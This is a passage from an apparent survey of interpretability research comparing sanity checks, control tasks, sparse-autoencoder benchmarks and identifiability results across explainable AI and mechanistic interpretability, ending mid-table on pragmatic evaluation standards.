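The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed the check because it highlighted the right object for each network and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed. In a photograph with one prominent object, a map that depends on the network and a map that merely outlines shapes may highlight the same thing. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the network, but it gives little assurance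 about using the method on ordinary photographs.

Methods that remove features, such as occlusion and SHAP, pass more reliably. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) tested them on four networks, whose tasks ranged from rating wine to classifying photographs. The methods passed, as the paper's theory had predicted.

XAI researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several and cites the criticism of the top-down order. It reports that SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave nearly the same maps after randomisation, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 even when the comparison took signs into account. Its maps computed at a late layer were more sensitive to the weights.

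Passing a randomisation test proves little by itself. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and then printed random scores would pass, because it would give a completely different map for every network, but its maps would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient for an attribution method.

### Probes and control tasks

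Language researchers faced the same problem with probes. Suppose a probe accurately labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The model may represent grammar, or its activations may only identify each word, while the probe memorises that "walk" is usually a verb. Researchers can check by training the same probe on a model with random weights. The probe may still do well, because even a random network passes on information about which word it received.

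Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a control that randomises the labels instead. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the method, describes two steps. Researchers first give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become an adverb. They then relabel the whole text with those tags and train a new probe on it. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The measure of interest is the difference between the two accuracies:

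selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas earlier researchers had compared them to thermometers. They found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective.

This control has critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached about 94% accuracy on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. It was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, although other evidence in the paper suggested it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. It reasons that if the probe alone were responsible for its accuracy on the control task, it should learn that task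 equally well from any representation.

Control tasks are now part of mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe them in their survey as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the representation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted them for probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on success and failure labels shuffled within each position.

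They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

MI researchers tried the random-network control on SAEs early. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained one SAE on a one-layer transformer and another on a copy with random weights. Many of the random copy's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and others responded to scattered pieces of text the researchers could not interpret. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone could explain. Automated scores of how well people or programs could describe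 the features also differed between the trained model and the random one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on larger models. They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
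- the model before any training
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding

The last version serves as a baseline for failure. The same word enters the network as different numbers each time, so no description of a feature should predict when that feature is active.

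For each SAE, the researchers picked 100 features at random and had a large Llama model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. They then gave the Llama model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the description alone, whether those tokens activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise scored close to chance (0.5). Measures of how accurately the SAE reproduced the activations also did not clearly separate trained from random models. The gap in description scores was larger in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result from a single-layer transformer.

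The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Readers debated it in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, where the finding was compared to the "dead salmon" of brain imaging. Some commenters blamed the scores rather than the SAEs. A feature that responds to only one token is very easy to describe, so a random network full of such features can score well. One commenter noted that all three random features he had found in the paper's appendix were of this kind. He also pointed to features that track a token's position in the text, which he did not expect a random transformer to have.

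Heap and colleagues themselves had evidence for this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues call this measure preliminary, but it does distinguish trained models from randomised ones. They also say that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and the paper's new title attributes the problem to the metrics.

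They suggested two reasons why a random network might yield describable features. The first is that random layers preserve structure in the input. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few concepts out of many, so that x = Dz, where z lists how active each concept is and D holds their directions. A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z is the same and still mostly zeros, so an SAE may find the same concepts. The second possibility is that random networks add sparse structure. In experiments with artificial data, SAEs needed few active features to describe a random network's output, almost regardless of the input. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

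If the first explanation is right, an SAE that finds words in a random network is detecting information the network carries. Presenting those features as something the network learned would be an error.

Language may be an especially easy case, because many words are rare and each has its own meaning. Heap and colleagues cite research on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A knight fork, for example, is a useful concept that can't be identified from any single move in the input.

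*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the raw activations of language models, without an SAE, and found a clear difference between trained models and random copies. Average detection scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and from 0.60 to 0.68 in their random copies. None of 175 features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random copies of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random copy of Mistral. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random copy of each model.

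### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature contributes to the activations. The paper compares fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. One had a random decoder that never changed, another had a random encoder, and the third had a decoder that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

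The table shows results for one common type of SAE on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reproduces the activations. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as the language of a text, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing copies feature values from one name to another. Copying the right values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

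| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions gave similar results. Features from the SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for those from the fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

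Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their table doesn't fully support this. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every measure. The SAE with a random decoder nearly matched the trained one on probing but did much worse on editing. Across three training runs each, trained SAEs were significantly better than handicapped ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

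Training can also move the nearly random decoder's features well away from their random starting points. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the limit makes it almost impossible for a feature to align closely with any particular concept, but a feature could still align substantially with one. Their stricter version is better evidence because its minimum similarity of 0.95 reduces the free component to about 0.31. Even then, probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

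Each of these SAEs was at least partly trained on the activations of a trained model. The comparison therefore shows how well an SAE can score on a benchmark without learning one of the two, good directions or good activation patterns, but not how well it would score without learning both. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that an SAE with tens of thousands of features will have some that match a given concept by chance, which helps explain the high probing scores.

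Their experiment with artificial data tests more directly whether SAEs find the right features, and it suggests that SAEs can reconstruct activations well without finding most of them. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at once. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

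### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin made two damaged copies of a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had entirely random weights, adjusted so that the usual number of features was active. The other kept the trained encoder but had a shuffled decoder, so that each feature contributed another feature's direction.

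| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing with more datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Separating related classes | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scored lower on every test. The drop is clear on five, but on the last, the original's score varied by 0.029 between repeated runs, so the gap of 0.044 is less convincing. Random weights still scored about 0.74 on both probing tests, and Chanin warns that someone could mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

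The shuffled decoder scored the same as the original on three tests. Those tests use only the encoder, so they cannot detect damage to the decoder.

Chanin's random SAE did much worse at causal editing than the baselines in Korznikov and colleagues' study, probably because half of each baseline SAE had been trained. The two results are compatible because training only part of an SAE recovers much of the score that a fully random one loses. Chanin also found that when researchers run sparse probing once on each of two SAEs, using the best single feature, the scores must differ by about 0.035 for them to be confident that the difference is real. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, but their headline gap in probing was only 0.03. SAEs with similar scores may differ in ways that the test is too noisy to detect.

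A benchmark can also pass this control and still be bad. The last two tests in the table detected both kinds of damage, yet Chanin advises against using them. In some settings, their scores fell as an SAE trained longer. On artificial data, where the right features are known, the test for removing a spurious correlation ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

### Whether the mistake was avoidable

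MI researchers applied the control much sooner after their method was introduced than XAI researchers did, so they did not simply overlook it. Saliency maps date from December 2013, and the randomisation tests came nearly five years later, in October 2018. Control tasks for probes followed in September 2019. Researchers proposed SAEs as a remedy for superposition in December 2022, and Bricken and colleagues ran them on random weights ten months later.

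Mechanistic interpretability researchers were slower to repeat the control as models grew. Heap and colleagues published in January 2025, more than six years after Adebayo and colleagues, and by then AI companies had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A good result on a one-layer transformer was weak evidence about models with dozens of layers. Critics of the saliency tests had already shown by 2021 that the outcome can change with the task.

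The specific weakness was also familiar. An SAE feature that responds to one token is much like a probe that memorises one tag per word, the problem for which Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. It also resembles a gradient × input map that shows the input's pen strokes whatever the model's weights are. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues as a model for their experiment. The papers by Korznikov and colleagues and by Chanin do not, even though the first has almost the same title as Adebayo and colleagues' paper. None of the three papers cites Hewitt and Liang.

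The SAE results show a milder failure than the guided backpropagation results. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves, which stayed almost the same when the network changed. Heap and colleagues compared average scores, which were similar even for features that differed in how closely they were tied to single tokens. Their finding is stronger evidence against the usual way of grading SAEs than against SAEs themselves, and it doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful in practice.

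The shuffled decoder was the easiest case to avoid. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had recommended that researchers look for changes that don't affect a method's output and ask whether the task can tolerate that insensitivity. Anyone who applied this advice to SAEBench could have seen, without running an experiment, that three of the six tests do not use half of the SAE.

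## Proofs that explanations are not unique, and the common standards proposed

An explanation can pass every control and still be one of many that fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine a single value for it. Researchers in both traditions have asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, and have often found that they are not. Feature attribution methods can give the same scores to networks that behave very differently, and in mechanistic interpretability a single network can have thousands of incompatible explanations.

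### What a SHAP score leaves open

People often use SHAP and integrated gradients to answer questions about changes to one input, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these methods' scores can be no better than guesswork for such questions unless the user knows more about the network.

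Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the network's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also requires two conditions that neural networks usually meet. The baseline must include values of the feature far from the input, as a black image does. The networks considered must also be flexible enough to behave differently near the input than farther away.

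Suppose a user wants to tell whether the output rises or falls with income, and she decides by some rule based only on the scores. Specificity is the rule's worst success rate among all networks whose output rises, and sensitivity is its worst success rate among those whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip is right half the time in both cases, which gives a total of 1, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee more.

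The idea of the proof is easiest to see with models that use only income. For these models, completeness and linearity force the income score to equal the output at the applicant's income minus the output at the baseline. In this invented example, the applicant earns 50 (in thousands) and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 40 | Output at 50 | Output at 60 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
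| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Income has the same score in models A and B, but a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C produce the same output for her at any income between 40 and 60, yet income's scores in the two models have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one can build a model that combines any behaviour near the input with any score, by adjusting what the model does elsewhere.

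This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks. To check, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying features to which the output was unusually sensitive. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

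Unlike the more elaborate methods, the simple gradient is guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, because it does not depend on a distant baseline.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. They calculated how many runs this takes when the output cannot change faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 1% from a 5% change in a single feature. When ten pixels change together, passing 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, and this figure grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

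The scores are still correct, since Model A's output is 0.3 higher for this applicant than at the baseline. The mistake is using that number to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a study of cancer trials. The study concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival in the trial as a whole, which such values do not by themselves justify.

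### Tens of thousands of explanations for seven neurons

A researcher who could look inside models A and B would find different weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network removes the ambiguity, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

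Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations and with the gates feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron in another of their XOR networks can be interpreted in more than one way. It is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. A researcher who sets the threshold between "on" and "off" at −0.003 will conclude that the neuron detects "not both", while one who sets it at 0.321 will conclude that it detects "neither". Each interpretation fits into a complete account of how the circuit computes XOR.

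Some researchers instead start with an algorithm and search the network for its intermediate steps. They copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check that the output changes as it would if the network used the algorithm. MIB uses this method to test whether a network carries the one when adding numbers. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

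As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. These counts are too low because the search skipped the largest circuits.

Some of these explanations differ very little. In the second XOR network, two of the four algorithms that matched use the same neurons and differ only in whether a signal stands for "A or B" or for its opposite. But other matches place the same step in different neurons, so they conflict over where the network computes it. The test for circuits was also lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right answers with the rest of the network removed. The completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues had used for the Mary circuit might have eliminated many of the 85 circuits. Méloux and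 colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuits, but found that this still left more than one explanation.

Large language models might also be less ambiguous than toy networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem could disappear in larger models, but think anyone who believes it will should explain why.

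### Maps that can find any algorithm

The XOR study looked for each step of an algorithm in particular neurons. Work on causal abstraction usually allows a step to be spread over a whole layer. Researchers apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the layer's activations as a new list of numbers, and look for the steps in that list. Most use only linear maps, assuming that networks store concepts as directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and they examine what happens when nonlinear maps are also allowed.

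They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, given fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs produce different activations, so no information about the input is lost. Another is that some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.

These assumptions suggest why the result holds. Even if the activations of a network with random weights only identify the prompt, a sufficiently flexible map can compute from them which name the prompt repeats and store the answer in one slot of its list. When a researcher replaces the contents of that slot with those from another prompt, the map can translate the altered list back into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map has then performed the computation that the researcher credits to the network, much as a powerful probe can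 memorise the labels it is meant to find.

Sutter and colleagues found this in practice. With non-linear maps, they matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the two-names task and correctly predicted the effect of 100% of the swaps. They also matched the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

The theorem does not apply to linear maps, but there is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map is too complex. Their experiments hint at one, because a perfect match required less complex maps as training progressed. The complexity of the map therefore carries some information about what the network has learned.

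### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. When they analysed the scan with standard methods, some small regions of the brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many regions that some passed the statistical test by chance, and the methods did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested many components of those activations in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% significance threshold, as about one in twenty will by chance. A probe also predicted the sentiment better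 than guessing.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations, but not the probe's success, which reflects the word information that even random networks pass on. The paper therefore compares the trained model with 100 randomised copies instead of with guessing. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + 100)

Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the copies significantly only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already present in the list of numbers that represents each word, and the comparison shows only what the trained layers add.

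*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than the statistical error behind the salmon result, because better statistics cannot choose between explanations that fit equally well. It distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. Underspecification means that there is too little evidence to choose between many explanations, and the paper considers it the main problem for attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, and it mainly affects ablation and the search for circuits.

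Researchers can address underspecification by narrowing the range of explanations they will accept, for example by allowing only simple probes. Overdetermination instead requires more tests of the network, usually with more targeted interventions.

The paper's example of overdetermination is a network that copies its input X, either 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Each candidate circuit keeps some units and sets the others to 0. The table shows how often each circuit's output differs from the network's when X is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

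| Circuit | No intervention | Someone sets A to 1 | Someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without interventions, unit A alone, unit B alone, and the two together are all circuits that fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which no amount of data can break because the two units are interchangeable. The interventions rule out both single-unit circuits and leave only the one that contains both units.

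Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reject the circuits with only one unit, so the solution is less new than the vocabulary. The right interventions are obvious in this network, but the paper acknowledges that a backup pathway in a large model may act only in some contexts, and that nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

### A saliency map and a circuit in the same terms

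To compare methods from both traditions, the paper proposes describing each method by three choices the researcher makes: which questions about the network the explanation must answer and how much each one matters, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure the error in its answers. The best explanation has the smallest average error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error, apart from differences the researcher decided beforehand to ignore.

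A network might output 1 for "dog" if either an ear or a snout is visible. For a photograph that shows both, a saliency map must give each a score. When someone covers parts of the image, the sum of the scores for those parts is the map's prediction of how far the output will fall. The error is the squared difference between that prediction and the actual drop.

| What someone covers | Real drop | Best scores for ear and snout |
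|---|---|---|
| Either part alone | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both parts together | 1 | Any two scores that add up to 1 |
| Each part alone and both together, equally weighted | 0, 0 and 1 | ⅓ and ⅓ |

If the researcher only covers both parts together, the task is not identifiable, because scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as ½ and ½. SHAP narrows the acceptable explanations to ½ and ½ by requiring equal scores for features that play the same role. With all three questions, the best scores are unique but get every answer wrong, predicting a drop of ⅓ for each part and ⅔ for both, because no sum of separate scores can represent "either is enough". The paper treats this poor fit as a separate failure from ambiguity and recommends reporting the remaining error.

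The example also shows that the paper's division does not fully separate the traditions. Either the ear or the snout is enough on its own for the answer "dog", so overdetermination affects the saliency map as well as circuits.

For the Mary circuit, an acceptable explanation is a set of GPT-2's attention heads. The basic question is how strongly the model's output favours "Mary" when researchers ablate all the other heads, and the error is the difference between that result and the full model's. The simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues rejected scores better on this measure, but it scores worse when the questions also cover what happens when parts of the circuit are missing. The apparent disagreement about which circuit is right is therefore partly about which questions to ask.

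### Causal claims and what supports them

Several groups proposed common standards in 2026. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They classify claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, in which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

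| Rung | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse | Refusal can be read off this layer |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | That change would have worked on that prompt |

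Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often claim more than evidence at their rung supports. Researchers using SAEs typically hope to have found the model's own set of concepts, but their evidence shows only that a sparse list of features reproduces the activations well. Descriptions of features predict when each feature is active but don't show what it does. Ablating a circuit shows that it affects the behaviour on the prompts tested, but the behaviour may also arise elsewhere in the model.

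What researchers can learn also depends on which interventions they can make. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if positive reviews in a dataset are always about one topic and negative reviews about another, no analysis of that data can separate the model's representation of sentiment from its representation of topic.

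They treat the top rung as largely out of reach without controlled data. Part of it is easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot treat a patient and also see what would have happened without treatment. It is harder to show that the change corresponds to a concept such as "harmful" and that the result holds for other prompts.

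The ladder applies equally well to feature attribution, although Joshi and colleagues' main examples come from work on models' internals. Erasing one word from a prompt and rerunning the model shows that word's effect in that prompt. In Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, the user of a SHAP score wants the same kind of information, but the score averages over other inputs.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

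Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose using interpretability to evaluate models, alongside benchmarks that measure only outputs. They argue that interpretability claims must first meet three ordinary scientific standards, each needed for a practical use. Engineers can use a claim to repair a fault only if it is falsifiable, because they need to know what result would show that they had found the wrong cause. Auditors can use it to detect bad reasoning behind a good answer only if it is reproducible. Developers can use it to prevent failures only if it predicts behaviour on new inputs.

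Their best example is a translation model that turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine word. But suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model is using a stereotype, or men, which would mean it is only passing on the gender. The researcher can't tell which from sentences like those in the training data, and has to try sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not.

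Their notion of reproducibility is therefore stricter than getting the same result twice, because the explanation has to hold when the inputs change. They think SAEs often fail this test. In one study they cite, a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues think mechanistic interpretability, with its causal work on internals, comes closer to the standard than explainable AI. They cite an earlier critique that heat maps and similar explanations based on inputs tend to build intuition without making a claim that could be wrong. That criticism is fair to a heat map presented without comment but less fair to attribution in general, since anyone can turn a score into a prediction about what will happen when the feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues had to turn SHAP scores into predictions before they could show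 that the scores failed.

### Five dimensions

The most detailed proposal is in a survey by Barez and colleagues, who want researchers to report results on five dimensions, not just the favourable ones. They wrote it for MI, and their advice on priorities covers SAEs, circuits, probes and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour). But most of their measures closely resemble ones used in feature attribution.

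| Dimension | Example of a measure | Closest relative in feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions | Correlation with single-feature effects |
| Completeness | Share of the model's performance that the explanation recovers | Sufficiency |
| Stability | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases | The same measure, for instance with new samples in LIME |
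| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency |
| Human interpretability | How much better people predict the model with the explanation than without it | DARPA's experiments with users |

"Completeness" here means something different from both the attribution axiom and Wang and colleagues' criterion. Specificity, which has no usual counterpart in attribution, measures how much of a component's total effect falls on the behaviour under study rather than on others.

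For the causal measures, let M be the model's average performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(without the parts) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(with only the parts) / M(full model)

In the network with two copies of its input, if M is the output when X is 1, unit A alone has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because B produces the same output when A is missing. The two units together score 1 on both. Requiring necessity as well as sufficiency therefore identifies the right circuit in this case, without the additional interventions in the dead-salmon paper.

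Stability is a weaker safeguard, because a program that always chose the first of two equally good circuits would give the same answer every time, even though the evidence did not favour that circuit. Barez and colleagues also admit that other measures would be reasonable, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies.

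### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

The XOR results led Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, to ask the easier question of whether two networks run the same algorithm, without trying to identify that algorithm.

Their method compares two networks by making variants of each, altering only components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, neither the variants nor the other network should be consistently closer, and the "congruity" score is near 1. The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variants.

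Sun and Toneva tested this on small transformers that they had programmed to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. Congruity was high between variants of the same program and averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the two-names task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families, which fits earlier findings that they use different circuits.

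Sun and Toneva's method does not fully avoid the ambiguity. To make variants of a pretrained model, they need to know which components don't matter, and they took that from published circuits. If several circuits fit equally well, which components are safe to alter depends on which circuit they choose. The method could still save a lot of work, since researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one that runs the same algorithm.

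### Whether different purposes need different standards

Philosophers of science have long argued that one thing can have several good explanations, because people want explanations for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, while a safety researcher wants to know how the same model will behave on untested inputs. On this view, having several explanations is not a problem, and it would be a mistake to hold a saliency map and a circuit to a common standard.

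Different purposes cannot account for the XOR results, however, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour, the kind of explanation and the test before counting, and still found tens of thousands of explanations. They accept that having so many may be harmless if all of them can be used to predict and control the network equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which involve different quantities but give the same predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations also give the same predictions in new cases, and the circuits with only A or only B stop matching the network when someone sets the other unit to 1.

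In reply, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no explanation is correct for every purpose. A researcher can choose the questions, the form of the explanation and the measure of error, but after that it is a matter of fact which explanation does best and whether others do equally well. If several do equally well, she should report all of them or describe what they have in common. She should also compare her result with results from randomised networks and state how uncertain it is. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some comparisons need only a single run of the network.

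This answer is persuasive for claims about what a network computes. The two traditions can ask different questions, but both must state them, which would have prevented the misuse of SHAP scores that Bilodeau and colleagues describe. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they already have. The paper concedes this and asks only that they disclose the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

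The proposals differ on whether the standard should include human understanding. The dead-salmon paper excludes studies of how people use explanations, because those studies measure what people understand rather than how closely an explanation fits the network. Barez and colleagues include human understanding as one of their five dimensions. Excluding it keeps the mathematics simpler but leaves out the user experiments that DARPA had insisted on. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the paper's advice that explanations should be simple enough for people to simulate in their heads, since only an experiment with people can show whether they are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism has the same gap, because a proof that a mechanism is unique would not show that anyone can understand it.

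## Whether usefulness is the standard both should meet

On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps someone do something better than they would without it. It might help a doctor catch more of a model's mistakes or an engineer repair a fault sooner. This standard can apply to either a saliency map or a circuit.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the best-known version of the view in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They sorted evaluations into three levels by how much they involve people. The examples in the last two columns are invented.

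| Level | Who takes part | For a saliency map | For a circuit |
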